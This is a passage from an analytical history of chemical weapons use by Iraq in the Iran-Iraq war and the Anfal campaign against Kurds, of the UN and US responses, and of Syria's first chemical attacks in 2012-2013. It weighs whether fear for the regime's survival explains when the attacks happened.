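Estimates for these years vary by a factor of about two, and "casualties" usually means the dead and injured together. Iran later charged that Iraqi chemical weapons had killed 1,200 people and injured 5,000 between May 1981 and March 1984. The Special Advisor's figures for the battles of 1983 and early 1984 add up to between 5,500 and 5,700 casualties, close to Iran's total of 6,200. However, the Special Advisor's list does not give its sources and may rest partly on Iranian claims, so the two counts may not be independent.

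In July 1986 a British representative at the disarmament conference in Geneva put total casualties from Iraqi chemical attacks so far at about 10,000. The Special Advisor's list comes to between 16,500 and 18,700 by then, and it leaves out many smaller attacks. Most of the difference comes from Faw, where the count depends heavily on whether it includes lightly injured men who returned to their units.

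Figures for the whole war diverge even more. The Wilson Center estimates that 100,000 Iranians were exposed, while NTI reports over one million casualties. NTI's figure is over ten times larger, even though exposure is the broader category, and is hard to reconcile with any of the battle-by-battle counts.

### Whether gas stopped the offensives

The Special Advisor concludes that chemical weapons helped Iraq turn back Iranian mass attacks "when all other methods failed", and bought time for its forces to regroup. CSIS gives them much less credit, calculating that gas caused only 3–5% of Iran's casualties even if every Iranian claim up to March 1984 is true. It argues that Iraq won its defensive battles through superior firepower, armour and aircraft, and because Iran kept sending infantry in human waves against prepared positions without proper support.

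Iraq's defensive positions were formidable. By 1982 Iraq had built lines of earth ramparts east of its main roads, with minefields, barbed wire and dug-in tanks. In front of them was a cleared zone where its artillery had measured the ranges in advance. It had nearly four times Iran's air power and three times its working armour and artillery. In the marshes it flooded ground to slow the attackers and ran power lines into the water to electrocute them. By 1986 an artificial lake 30 kilometres long and 1,800 metres wide shielded the bunkers around Basra.

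Comparing the battles gives some idea of how much gas contributed.

| Iranian offensive | Pressure on Baghdad | Reported chemical use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basra, July–August 1982 | High | Tear gas | Iraq held, Iran lost heavily |
| Mandali, October 1982 | Medium | Gas of an unknown kind | Small Iranian gains |
| Basra–Baghdad road, February 1983 | Medium | None | Iraq held |
| Haj Omran, July–August 1983 | Low | Mustard | Iran advanced ten miles |
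| Mehran, July–August 1983 | Low | Mustard | Iran took the heights |
| Panjwin, October–November 1983 | Low | Mustard | Iran gained ground but not the town |
| Southern marshes, February–March 1984 | Medium | Mustard and tabun | Iraq held the road but lost northern Majnoon |
| Southern marshes, March 1985 | Medium | Mustard and tabun | Inconclusive |
| Faw, February 1986 | Medium | Mustard and tabun | Iran took Faw and kept it until 1988 |

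Iraq used nothing stronger than tear gas in two of its clearest defensive victories, in July 1982 and February 1983. Iran made most of its gains in battles where Iraq used mustard gas. Iraq probably used mustard where the rest of its defence was weakest, in mountains and marshes and at a port it had failed to guard, so it was likely to do badly in those battles anyway. Comparing the battles in the table therefore understates what gas achieved. The share of casualties caused by gas may also understate its effect, since breaking up one assault at the right time can matter more than the number of casualties suggests.

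It is hard to find a battle before 1987 that Iraq would clearly have lost without chemical weapons. Panjwin is perhaps the best candidate, but elite Republican Guard units had also arrived to defend the town. At Faw, Iraq caused more chemical casualties than in any earlier battle, but the Iranians stayed for two years.

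## Iraq against Iranians and Kurds, 1987–1988

Iraq used almost two-thirds of its chemical weapons in the last 18 months of the war, according to the Special Advisor to the DCI. During those months, Iran weakened and Iraq began to win. Chemical attacks became more frequent as the danger passed, although they should have become rarer if the survival explanation were right. Iraq also aimed many of the attacks at people who could not threaten Saddam.

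### Basra and the fear of a slow defeat

In January 1987 Iran, which still held Faw, sent tens of thousands of men, most of them poorly trained volunteers, against the defences around the artificial lake near Basra. The attack stalled. Human Rights Watch's *Prelude to Anfal* calls it Iran's last human-wave offensive, since Tehran now acknowledged that it could not sustain such losses. The Special Advisor's list, which covers only selected chemical attacks, has no entry for that month, but it records thousands of Iranian casualties from mustard at Umm ar-Rasas, in the Shatt al-Arab, in December 1986, and 5,000 from mustard and tabun near Basra in April 1987.

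Baghdad was under moderate pressure that winter. Iran was threatening Basra, but the Iraqi army held together, and the loss of Faw had made the United States more willing to side with Iraq. On 4 March Iranian troops and fighters from both main Kurdish parties pushed eight miles into northern Iraq, tying down soldiers Saddam wanted at Basra.

About ten days later, Saddam met his senior officers for five hours. According to at least two accounts, he told them he feared a "defeat by attrition". If he did, the remark is the best evidence from these years that he was worried about survival, since it concerns what he himself expected. However, Human Rights Watch warns that any outsider's account of the meeting is highly speculative and that scholars disagree about how much danger Iraq was in. Saddam may instead have seen Iran's failure at Basra as a turning point and a chance to press his advantage.

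### The Kurdish villages

On 18 March the regime put Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid in charge of the Kurdish north. Two army corps had previously set policy towards the peshmerga, the Kurdish guerrillas. A decree of 29 March made al-Majid's decisions binding on every military, civilian and security agency in the region, giving him powers there equal to the president's. He later told aides that he had given himself two years to finish off the guerrillas.

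In early April the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), one of the two main Kurdish parties, overran dozens of small army posts and took hundreds of prisoners. Iraq responded on 15 April by gassing the valley where the PUK had its headquarters, with little effect. The next afternoon, Iraqi aircraft gassed Balisan and Sheikh Wasan, two villages in another valley. The PUK had a regional command there, but most of its fighters were away, so most of the victims were their families and neighbours. Human Rights Watch considers this the regime's first fully documented chemical attack on civilians.

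Human Rights Watch estimates that the attack killed at least 225 people and perhaps as many as 400. New Hampshire Public Radio (2005) gives 233. Gas did not cause all of these deaths. When survivors reached a hospital in the city of Erbil, security police forced the doctors at gunpoint to stop treating them and took the patients to a detention centre. Between 64 and 142 died there of untreated injuries, hunger and neglect. Another 70 or so men and boys disappeared, and the police probably executed them. More than half of the victims may have died in custody, when they were no longer a military target.

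The regime's fight for survival may still explain why it used gas. The guerrillas were helping Iran and drawing troops away from Basra, and Iraqi ground forces had never managed to enter the Balisan valley. Gas could reach places for which Iraq had no soldiers to spare. But survival does not explain why the police withheld treatment from children, or why al-Majid then had the army destroy villages. It destroyed at least 703 Kurdish villages in 1987, many along main roads that the government already controlled.

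On 20 June al-Majid ordered corps commanders to bombard the remaining "prohibited" areas at random, by day and night, "to kill the largest number of persons present". The army was to interrogate and then execute anyone between 15 and 70 whom it captured there. The order applied to every weapon the corps had, although it did not mention chemical weapons, and it stayed in force throughout 1988. Under it, commanders no longer needed an enemy offensive or a particular guerrilla unit as a reason to attack.

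Some officials hesitated. Al-Majid complained that a former corps commander, a long-standing party member, had questioned the policy in front of Saddam and left some villages standing. Security agencies asked about the execution clause so often that al-Majid's office told them to stop asking. These documents record doubts about demolitions and executions, but none about gas.

### Sardasht

On 28 June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas on the crowded centre of Sardasht, a mainly Kurdish town in north-western Iran. Iraq had attacked Balisan and Sheikh Wasan with chemical weapons ten weeks earlier, and not all the dead at Sardasht were civilians. Asadzade nevertheless calls Sardasht the first chemical attack in history aimed explicitly at a purely civilian population.

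The usual death toll given for Sardasht is 130. KGNA's Kurdish account, *بمباران شیمیایی سردشت ١٩٨٧* ("The chemical bombing of Sardasht, 1987"), breaks this down into 109 civilians and 21 military personnel and reports that only ten died in the first hours. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports 110 immediate deaths. KGNA's timing is more plausible for mustard, which often kills through lung damage over days or weeks.

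Estimates of the injured range from 8,000 to 12,000, although Rudaw reports that Iran has officially registered only 1,380 victims. In *Mortality rate of people exposed to Mustard Gas during Iran-Iraq war* (2022), Iranian researchers tracked 1,203 registered survivors until March 2019. By then 148 had died, compared with the 218 expected from national mortality rates, but deaths from respiratory disease were 75% higher than expected. The researchers credit special medical care for the low total. The study excluded everyone who died in the first two weeks and may also have missed people who died before registering, so its result does not show that the attack did little lasting harm.

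Pressure on Baghdad was medium at most by then, since Iran's major offensive had failed five months earlier. Asadzade argues that Iraq turned to unprotected civilians because Iranian troops had become better at protecting themselves against gas, and that it aimed to demoralise the population and put pressure on Iran's leaders. Gas had a different purpose here than in the marshes, since the people of Sardasht were not threatening to break through an Iraqi line. Iraq may still have hoped that terror would shorten a war it feared losing slowly, but the threat to the regime was much less immediate than it had been at Basra.

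### Anfal

Between 23 February and 6 September 1988, Iraq carried out eight offensives against the rural Kurdish population. It called them "the Anfal", after a chapter of the Koran whose title means "the spoils". Soldiers destroyed villages, moved the inhabitants out and executed tens of thousands of people. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq's Crime of Genocide* (1994) puts the dead at between 50,000 and 100,000, many of them women and children, based on 18 tons of captured government documents and interviews with more than 350 witnesses. Kurdish leaders put the number at about double that, and Fox News reports estimates as high as 180,000.

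Gas killed a small share of the Kurds who died in the Anfal offensives. Human Rights Watch compiled a table of chemical attacks on Kurds that eyewitnesses confirmed, and its 29 entries for Anfal add up to roughly 350 to 550 deaths. The true number must be higher, because the table gives no death toll for several attacks and omits those that no witness could confirm. Even if gas killed ten times as many people, shooting would account for most of the dead.

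The army used gas mainly to make the rest of the campaign easier. Nearly every phase opened with chemical attacks that drove villagers out of their homes so that troops could capture them. Other attacks hit guerrilla bases or retreating fighters, or punished villages that had supported the guerrillas. Human Rights Watch considers punishment the purpose of the attack on Goktapa on 3 May, which killed between 154 and 300 people.

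The timing of Anfal does not fit the prediction that chemical weapons use falls when pressure eases. Al-Majid had the powers and standing orders he needed by June 1987, but according to Human Rights Watch he lacked troops and equipment, because so many were still committed to the Iranian front. As Iran weakened and the pressure on the regime eased, Iraq could spare units to attack the Kurds in the north, including the Republican Guard for the first offensive.

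### Halabja and Saddam's role

In mid-March 1988 Iranian Revolutionary Guards and peshmerga captured Halabja, a Kurdish town near the border. Many of its Iraqi defenders surrendered after losing their only escape road. On 16 March Iraqi aircraft gassed the town with its inhabitants still inside. Human Rights Watch puts the deaths at 3,200 to 5,000, while other accounts usually give 5,000. An editorial from VOA, the American government's broadcaster, also reports about 10,000 injured.

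The same editorial seems right to deny that Halabja was "a desperate act of a regime caught in a stalemated war". Losing one border town is a single sign of existential pressure, so the pressure was low, or medium if one also counts the Iranian positions still facing Basra. The editorial is less convincing when it treats the attack as part of Anfal. Palkki and Rubin's *Saddam Hussein's role in the gassing of Halabja* (2021) excludes it because Anfal targeted only villages. The attack looks more like punishment for the loss of the town.

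Iraq blamed Iran, and an American spokesman suggested a week later that Iran might have used gas there too. But Palkki and Rubin cite a file of Iraqi telegrams from that month about enemy losses from "special strikes" around Halabja. "Special" was the Iraqi military's usual euphemism for "chemical".

It is harder to establish whether Saddam personally ordered the attack. Palkki and Rubin searched captured Iraqi records, interrogation reports and memoirs and found no direct proof that he explicitly ordered it. They conclude that he created an environment in which his commanders considered gassing Kurds permissible and even desirable. Some histories are less cautious. Saddam rejected the charge when he appeared in court in 2004, but Pierre Razoux's *The Iran–Iraq War* says that he did not deny ordering the attack. The court never ruled on his guilt for Halabja because Iraq had already executed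 him for another massacre.

The evidence for earlier attacks is stronger. Palkki and Rubin cite a military intelligence file on Saddam's orders to use chemical weapons in the "Balisan Basin", with papers dated from 11 March to 6 May 1987. If the first date marks the start of planning, Saddam was considering gas there before he appointed al-Majid and before the PUK offensive that supposedly prompted the April attacks.

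The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team behind the Special Advisor's report, judged that Saddam kept control of chemical weapons away from the regular military leadership during the war and had sole authority to release them. Its volume *Regime Strategic Intent* also describes subordinates who acted on what they took to be his implied wishes. Al-Majid boasted to party officials that he had threatened to gas the villages of Kurds who fought for the government, as if the decision were his own. Perhaps Saddam gave general permission in 1987 and left al-Majid, his cousin, to choose the targets. An Iraqi document of 20 March 1988, four days after Halabja, concerns approval for "special air strikes" in the second Anfal offensive, so commanders apparently still needed someone's permission. Al-Majid's testimony is of little help, because he denied to American interrogators that he had any part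 in gassing Kurds.

### Faw and the offensives of 1988

In April 1988 Iraq recaptured Faw, which Iran had held for two years, in about 36 hours. It used mustard and nerve agent, again against soldiers but this time while attacking. The Special Advisor's list gives Iranian casualties only as "1,000s". Iraq attacked in much the same way around the lake near Basra in May, in the Majnoon Islands in June and on the south-central border in July, each time causing hundreds or thousands of chemical casualties. By the end of July it had regained everything it had lost since 1983.

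Baghdad was under little pressure throughout these months. Iraq chose where and when to fight, and its forces vastly outnumbered the Iranians. It would probably have won most of these battles without gas, though perhaps more slowly and with more Iraqi deaths. The Wilson Center reports that between 1986 and 1988 Iraq went from relying on chemical weapons in defence to building them into its attacks. Iraq made little effort to hide its use of them. The Wilson Center also reports that Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz acknowledged in 1988 that Iraq used chemical weapons, adding only that Iran had started it.

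Saddam feared a slow defeat in 1987, and he may have seen using gas in the offensives as a way to end a war that might still destroy him. The survival explanation could therefore account for the offensives, but not for the attacks that followed the war.

### After the ceasefire

The ceasefire between Iran and Iraq took effect on 20 August 1988. Five days later, in the last Anfal offensive, Iraqi aircraft gassed more than thirty villages in a single morning along a strip of Badinan, in the far north. Human Rights Watch documented 33 to 37 immediate deaths on 24 and 25 August. It has no figures for several villages, and its count excludes people who died later.

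There is little sign of existential pressure here. The Iranian army had stopped fighting, the guerrillas had lost their main ally, and Iraq was recovering territory with its whole army available. The regime may have feared that the Kurds would rebel again in a future war, but that fear would justify attacking them at any time. These attacks fit impunity much better. The villagers could not retaliate with gas, and Iraq had gassed Kurds for more than a year without losing the foreign support it needed to finish the war.

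### How much Iraq used

Iraq later declared to UN inspectors that between 1983 and 1988 it had used about 1,800 tons of mustard, 140 tons of tabun and more than 600 tons of sarin, in roughly 100,000 bombs, shells and rockets. These figures are the most complete available, but they are best taken as an indication of scale, because a government hiding weapons has a reason to exaggerate how many it has already used. Iraq made false declarations in 1991, and inspectors found a document in 1998 that pointed to further deception.

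If almost two-thirds of these weapons were used in the final 18 months, Iraq was using them at more than four times its earlier monthly rate. Some of the increase reflects growing production, as it had in earlier years. Iraq also had a reason to use its nerve agents soon, because they kept poorly in storage. But a government that regarded gas as a weapon for emergencies would have let production fall or accepted some waste once the emergencies stopped. Iraq suspended production only when the war was over. The prediction that use falls as pressure eases fails for Iraq, whether one counts weapons, targets or the kinds of operation in which Iraq used them.

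### What Saddam believed

The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Saddam thought weapons of mass destruction had "helped to save the Regime multiple times". He believed gas had halted Iran's ground offensives. Former Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan, whom the group considered one of Saddam's more independent subordinates, said after his capture that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in the ground fighting. Saddam gave gas less credit for the ceasefire. According to a former minister, he thought missile strikes on Tehran and the recapture of Faw had forced Iran to accept it.

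Most of this evidence comes from prisoners who expected to stand trial, and the claim that gas saved the country also served as their excuse for using it. The Survey Group acknowledged that detainees protected themselves, though it checked their statements against captured documents where it could. Saddam probably did believe that gas had saved the country, since several officials described this belief and it fits his later attachment to these weapons. The testimony is weaker evidence of why he first used gas in 1983, when he could not yet have known how well it would work.

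The battles of 1982–1986 give little reason to think he was right, but the end of the war gives more. When Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, explained in a letter to Iranian officials why he had accepted the ceasefire, he mentioned Iraq's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's inability to counter them. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then acting commander of the armed forces, later said that Halabja had frightened even the Revolutionary Guard leaders. If Iraq struck the city of Tabriz in the same way, he said, "there would be nothing we could do about it".

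Asadzade relies on this testimony to argue that gas was the deciding factor. Both men had a reason to stress gas, since a banned weapon is a more respectable explanation for failure than bad strategy. But Khomeini's letter is hard to dismiss, because he wrote it at the time to the people who ran the war. In it he also reported that his commanders did not expect a quick victory. Asadzade lists other causes too, including a shortage of volunteers, a failing economy, Iraq's stronger army and the American navy in the Gulf. Gas probably helped end the war sooner, but by July 1988 Saddam no longer needed peace to survive, because his army was winning.

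Saddam believed that gas had saved him and, whether or not he was right, this made him want to have it ready for the next war. He boasted publicly of his chemical weapons on 2 April 1990, and within a month Iraq had restarted production.

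## How the United Nations and Iraq's backers responded, 1984–1993

By the end of the war, Saddam had reason to think that gas worked and that he faced few consequences for using it. UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks in every year from 1984 to 1988. The Security Council condemned the attacks each time but never penalized Iraq for them.

### Findings without a culprit, 1984–1985

Iran first accused Iraq of chemical attacks in a letter to the UN on 3 November 1983. Iraq opposed an investigation, but Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar felt "duty-bound" to find out the facts and sent four specialists to Iran in March 1984. He asked them whether chemical weapons had been used and, if so, which ones and how much, but not who had used them. In the *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (UN Security Council, 1984), they unanimously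 concluded that aerial bombs had spread mustard and tabun in the areas they inspected. Iranian soldiers had told them the attacking aircraft were Iraqi, but the specialists did not identify the user in their conclusions.

On 30 March the Council condemned the attacks in a presidential statement, also without naming Iraq. The Council's president issues such statements on behalf of its members, and they carry less legal weight than resolutions. Declassified American documents collected in *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003) show how closely this matched Iraq's wishes. The day before, the Iraqi diplomat Nizar Hamdoon had told the State Department that Iraq preferred a statement to a resolution. He wanted it to mention earlier resolutions and progress towards ending the war, and not to identify any country as responsible. The State Department noted in a memo that the draft "contains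 all three elements Hamdoon wanted".

Iraq used both agents again in the marshes in March 1985. This time the Secretary-General sent a doctor, Manuel Dominguez, to examine Iranian patients in European hospitals. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* summarises his finding that mustard had injured Iranian soldiers. The UN Security Council (1985) said it was "appalled" that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian soldiers, but it still did not name Iraq, the only plausible culprit. Three days later Iraq told the Secretary-General that it would use "all means available to it" if Iran attacked again.

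### The Council names Iraq, 1986–1987

Iran attacked again, at Faw, and Iraq responded with more gas than it had used before. On 24 February 1986, two weeks into the battle, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 582. It was the first resolution of the war to condemn the use of chemical weapons, Asadzade notes, but it did not name Iraq as the user.

A second team of specialists reached Iran two days after the vote. It found that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons "on many occasions", mostly mustard but also nerve agent, and on a larger scale than before. On 21 March, two years after the first investigation, the UN Security Council named Iraq for the first time. It again chose a presidential statement, in which it also condemned the prolongation of the war, mainly a criticism of Iran. Iraq's foreign minister complained that the statement lacked balance and dwelt on "secondary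 issues". Iraq had refused to admit the specialists and, according to the Wilson Center, also turned down their offer to investigate its own accusations against Iran.

In the spring of 1987, Iraq let a UN team in for the first time. The specialists found that Iraqi forces had used gas again and it was now injuring Iranian civilians. In a Tehran hospital they saw a four-year-old girl less than two hours before she died from mustard gas. In Iraq they examined soldiers with mustard injuries and shells that the Iraqis said they had captured from Iran. The shells held no trace of mustard, and the team could not determine how the soldiers had been injured. On 14 May the UN Security Council again named Iraq as the user, but mentioned the Iraqi casualties alongside the Iranian ones. A reader could easily have concluded that both armies were using gas.

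Six weeks later Iraqi aircraft gassed Sardasht. The Council's next resolution, 598 of 20 July 1987, demanded a ceasefire. Its preamble deplored the use of chemical weapons, but the resolution did not identify who had used them or who had started the war.

### Halabja and the resolutions of 1988

After Halabja, the deadliest chemical attack of the war, the Secretary-General sent one medical specialist. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN complains in its *Letter dated 30 July 2002* (2002) that he could only examine patients. He found that chemical weapons had injured many civilians, but he had no munitions experts with him who might have established whose weapons they were. The Mission blames "political expediency" and alleges that some Security Council members wanted an arms embargo on Iran, which a finding against Iraq would have made awkward. Iran was a party to the dispute, so its account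 of other governments' motives needs caution. Even so, the drop from four specialists in 1984 to one after Halabja is striking.

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 612 on 9 May 1988, from a draft by West Germany, Italy and Japan. It "vigorously" condemned the use of chemical weapons and said it expected "both sides" to refrain in future. This was a retreat from two earlier statements in which the Council had named Iraq, even though a resolution carries more weight than a statement.

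Iraq gassed Iranian troops near Basra that month and in the Majnoon Islands in June. UN specialists reported in July that chemical attacks were becoming more intense and more frequent, and the Secretary-General noted that only a few weeks had passed since the resolution. Another team went to Iraq to investigate new accusations against Iran. The Iraqis showed the team nine patients with limited injuries and some rusty, leaking grenades, but the team could not confirm an Iranian attack. About two weeks after Iran accepted the ceasefire, Iraqi bombs injured civilians near the Iranian town of Oshnaviyeh.

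On 26 August 1988, after the fighting between Iran and Iraq had ended, the Security Council adopted Resolution 620. It encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate promptly whenever a member state reported a chemical attack, and promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" against any future use, "wherever and by whomever committed". The resolution did not name Iraq or mention the Kurds, although Iraqi aircraft had gassed more than thirty Kurdish villages the day before.

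The UN then asked to send experts to investigate the attacks on the Kurds. Iraq refused on 16 September, and the Security Council let the refusal stand. Iraq's defence minister, Adnan Khairallah, told reporters that the Kurds were Iraqis and the matter was internal, exploiting an old doubt about whether the Geneva Protocol covered civil wars.

| Council response | Named Iraq as the user? | What Iraq did afterwards |
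|---|---|---|
| Statement, March 1984 | No | Mustard and tabun in the marshes, March 1985 |
| Statement, April 1985 | No | Mustard and tabun at Faw, February 1986 |
| Resolution 582, February 1986 | No | Further use during the Faw campaign |
| Statement, March 1986 | Yes | Mustard at Umm ar-Rasas, December 1986 |
| Statement, May 1987 | Yes | Mustard on Sardasht, June 1987 |
| Resolution 598, July 1987 | No | Anfal and Halabja, from February 1988 |
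| Resolution 612, May 1988 | No | Gas in its offensives until July 1988 |
| Resolution 620, August 1988 | No | Refused entry to UN experts, September 1988 |

Iraq kept using chemical weapons despite these responses. The sequence of events is not enough to show that the responses encouraged Iraq, because its growing production of the weapons and the timing of Iranian offensives explain much of the escalation before 1988.

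### Why nobody punished Iraq

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto sanctions, and two of them, France and the Soviet Union, were selling Iraq arms. In March 1984 the British and French representatives joined Iraq in asking the American ambassador for "restraint" over Iran's complaint. The United States told its delegate to gather support for a motion of "no decision" on Iran's draft resolution, and to abstain if that failed. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological incidents, records that Iran asked in April 1987 for a mandatory embargo on chemical exports to Iraq. In 1988 the Council called on states to control such exports but did not impose an embargo.

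Iraq's backers feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of gas. American talking points from December 1983 described any major reversal for Iraq as "a strategic defeat for the West". Iran had held American diplomats hostage and was still refusing a ceasefire. This made it easy to treat Iran as the main obstacle to peace, and some official texts did so while also condemning the gas.

Trade mattered too, though probably less. The State Department pressed the American Export-Import Bank to finance sales to Iraq, and Washington promoted a pipeline that would have carried Iraqi oil through Jordan. On 5 March 1984, the day the United States publicly condemned Iraq's chemical attacks, a State Department official told a congressional aide that the department had not objected to the sale of 2,000 heavy trucks. When asked whether the trucks had a military purpose, he said the department "presumed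 that this was Iraq's intention, and had not asked".

Iraq's claims that Iran also used gas helped governments that wanted to avoid taking a position, because even an unproven accusation made it sound fair to blame both sides. After Halabja, the US State Department also accused Iran. The Trench (2018), a website on chemical disarmament, identifies a Defense Intelligence Agency message of 23 March 1988 as a possible source of that allegation. The message attributed most of the deaths to an agent that Iraq had supposedly never used.

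### What Washington knew

American officials knew about the attacks by late 1983. The documents that Battle collected include 1983 intelligence about Iraq's "almost daily" use of chemical weapons and a memo of 21 November 1983 that mentions attacks on "Kurdish insurgents". A cable attached to the memo dates Iraq's first use of lethal agents to October 1982. If that is right, the unidentified gas at Mandali was worse than tear gas, and Iraq first used lethal agents nine months before Haj Omran, when Iranian troops were much nearer to Baghdad. That would make survival a somewhat more plausible explanation for the first attack, though pressure on the regime was already lower than it had been in July 1982.

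The State Department warned in November 1983 that Iraq, "given its desperation to end the war", might use gas again, especially if Iran threatened to break through in a large attack. Iran attacked through the marshes three months later, and Iraq used gas again.

The Reagan administration had until then decided only to monitor Iraq's chemical weapons programme. The State Department cited American neutrality in the war, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the low chance that protest would work. In a memo, the department now argued that the United States had to respond somehow to keep its opposition to chemical warfare credible. Five days later, President Reagan signed a directive on the war that did not mention chemical weapons. In December his envoy Donald Rumsfeld went to Baghdad, where he briefly told Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz that chemical weapons were one of several things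 that made it difficult to help Iraq more. According to detailed notes, he did not mention them to Saddam.

American policy became firmer in March 1984, at least in public. Officials stopped a shipment of chemicals at a New York airport because they suspected Iraq would make weapons from it. The 5 March statement named Iraq, which the UN did not do for another two years. American diplomats in Baghdad thought the Iraqis were "stunned". But when a reporter asked later that month whether the finding would affect plans for closer relations, the State Department's spokesman answered "No". A presidential directive of 5 April called for both "unambiguous" condemnation of chemical warfare and plans "to avert an Iraqi collapse". The United States and Iraq restored full diplomatic relations in November.

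American help later included battlefield intelligence. Asadzade reports that Washington gave Iraq images and maps of Iranian troop movements, which he considers instrumental in Iraq's chemical attacks of 1988. He does not show how much Iraq depended on them, but the Americans who supplied them almost certainly knew by then that Iraq was using chemical weapons.

### Whether American pressure could have worked

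Asadzade argues that the passive response probably emboldened Saddam. The declassified records do not support the stronger claim in The Nation's *US to Hussein* that Rumsfeld and Reagan let Iraq know it was "just fine" to keep using chemical weapons. American diplomats protested in private, warned Iraq that public criticism was coming, and then criticised it in public. But they also assured Iraq that nothing else would change, which was a mistake if they wanted the attacks to stop.

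The Wilson Center, by contrast, argues that the United States had little or no ability to influence Iraq's use of chemical weapons, though it accepts that Washington knew far more than it admitted. Captured Iraqi files show that Saddam distrusted the Americans even while they were helping him, so he was unlikely to believe either their encouragement or their threats.

The evidence that pressure worked is thin. A State Department paper of November 1984 says that Iraq stopped using chemical weapons after an American protest in November 1983 and resumed in February 1984. But the pause began as the fighting at Panjwin was ending and lasted until Iran's next big offensive, so Iraq may simply have had less reason to use gas. Iraq's efforts to keep its name out of UN texts are better evidence, because they show that the regime cared at least somewhat about foreign opinion.

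But the claim that Washington had no influence is also largely untested. The American records up to the end of 1984 show no attempt to make credits, trade or diplomatic relations conditional on Iraq giving up gas. Such a threat might have failed in February 1984, when Iranian troops were close to the Basra road. By the logic of gambling for resurrection, it would have had a better chance in 1988, when Saddam was winning, especially of stopping the gassing of Kurdish villages. The Council retreated that year to addressing "both sides".

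### What Iraq could expect to pay

By early 1988, the UN had confirmed chemical attacks and identified Iraq as responsible, but Iraq had faced no consequences. Arms and money had continued to arrive after each UN statement. An Iraqi official could reasonably have put the risk of serious punishment near zero, as long as Iraq was fighting Iran.

Iraqi officials talked as if they had drawn this conclusion. Two weeks after Halabja, the head of the Iraqi News Agency's Cairo office said a government spokesman had told him the military might target large Iranian cities with chemical weapons. On 1 July, between the two resolutions of 1988, Aziz told journalists in Bonn that Iraq had a right to use "all means" against invaders, including chemical weapons.

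Iraq's risk of being punished for using chemical weapons rose slightly after its war with Iran ended. In September 1988 the American Secretary of State accused Iraq of gassing Kurds and warned that relations would suffer. The Senate voted unanimously for economic sanctions, but the bill never became law. In August 1990 the Security Council imposed a binding trade embargo on Iraq within days, but for invading Kuwait rather than for using chemical weapons. The Council could therefore have punished Iraq earlier if its permanent members had agreed to do so.

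### From export controls to a ban on possession

Governments made more progress in restricting the supply of chemicals than in punishing attacks. The Wilson Center reports that before 1984 Iraq faced no obstacles to buying what its programme needed abroad. In November 1983 the State Department acknowledged that foreign firms had given Iraq "essential assistance". On 30 March 1984 the United States announced controls on exports to Iran and Iraq of chemicals used to make weapons. Other supplier countries introduced their own controls, and in 1985 Australia brought a number of them together to coordinate their lists of controlled chemicals, in what became known as the Australia Group.

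These controls came too late to stop Iraq, whose chemical attacks peaked in 1988. Earlier controls might have achieved more than any condemnation, because Iraq seems to have used its agents about as fast as it could make them. The Council at first asked states to restrict sales only to Iran and Iraq. Resolution 620 widened this request to any country that had used chemical weapons illegally or was suspected of it on substantial grounds.

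The weak response also gave other governments a reason to acquire chemical weapons. A UN official who had taken part in the 1984 investigation warned that Iran might make its own if the world did not condemn Iraq. Iran did start a programme, and in 1987 it sent mustard-filled munitions to Libya. By July 1988 UN specialists were warning that continued use of the weapons in this war made their use in later wars more likely.

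In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to strengthen the Geneva Protocol. They condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for an early treaty banning the weapons entirely, but again did not name Iraq. Negotiators in Geneva had been working on such a treaty for years, and in 1992 they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. While stockpiles were lawful, outsiders had no violation to investigate until the weapons were used. A ban on possession allowed inspectors to act in peacetime, before a ruler fighting for survival had the weapons available. But the convention bound only the states that joined it, and neither Iraq nor Syria signed it when it opened in January 1993.

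## Syria from the first attacks to Ghouta, 2012–2013

When its civil war began, Syria had one of the largest chemical arsenals in the world. French intelligence put it at more than 1,000 tonnes, mostly mustard and sarin, according to The Trench's *We All Fall Down Part 1*. Because Assad had these weapons before he needed them, the timing of Syria's first attacks is a better test of the survival explanation than the timing of Iraq's. Iraq may have held back mustard in 1982 only because the agent was not yet ready.

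### The crisis of July 2012

By the summer of 2012 the government had lost much of the northern countryside. On 18 July a bomb at a meeting of security chiefs in Damascus killed the defence minister and his deputy, Assef Shawkat, who was Assad's brother-in-law. Rebels were fighting inside the capital that week, and days later they entered Aleppo, Syria's largest city. Soldiers were deserting in large numbers, and in August the prime minister fled to Jordan. Iran provided money and advisers, and Russia vetoed Security Council resolutions, but neither had sent enough forces to rescue Assad. Even counting their help, three of the four signs of existential pressure were present, including the threat to the capital, so the pressure was high.

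There is no reliable report of a chemical attack in that month. On 23 July, five days after the bombing, a Syrian spokesman acknowledged that the country had chemical weapons and said it would use them only against foreign aggression, never against Syrians. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Eastern and Western Ghouta Sarin Attack* (2020), a summary of a criminal complaint to German prosecutors, treats this as Syria's official admission that it had the weapons. The statement was also a threat, because governments considering intervention now had to take the risk of a sarin attack into account. The arsenal could therefore help Assad survive without his using it.

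The government escalated with other weapons first. In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study of chemical attacks in the war, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) describe how the air force began bombing cities in March 2012 and dropping improvised "barrel bombs" in August. The first chemical attack they consider credible came on 23 December in Khalidiya, a district of Homs. By then rebels had also captured Eastern Ghouta, a belt of towns on the edge of Damascus, and were overrunning army bases. The army could not replace the men it was losing. The government was still under heavy pressure, arguably more than in July, since it held less ground.

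The first attack therefore fits the survival explanation much better in Syria than in Iraq, which first used mustard on a minor front while its position was improving. But the fit depends on a single incident, in Homs, and UN investigators later decided that they had too little credible information about it to pursue it.

In 2013 the pressure on the government eased to medium. It lost Raqqa, a provincial capital, in March, and rebels still threatened Damascus. But the army was no longer breaking. Iran was helping to organise loyalist militias that filled gaps in the army, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran backs, sent fighters who helped retake the border town of Qusayr in June. Most of the reported chemical attacks of this period, including the deadliest, came after this improvement.

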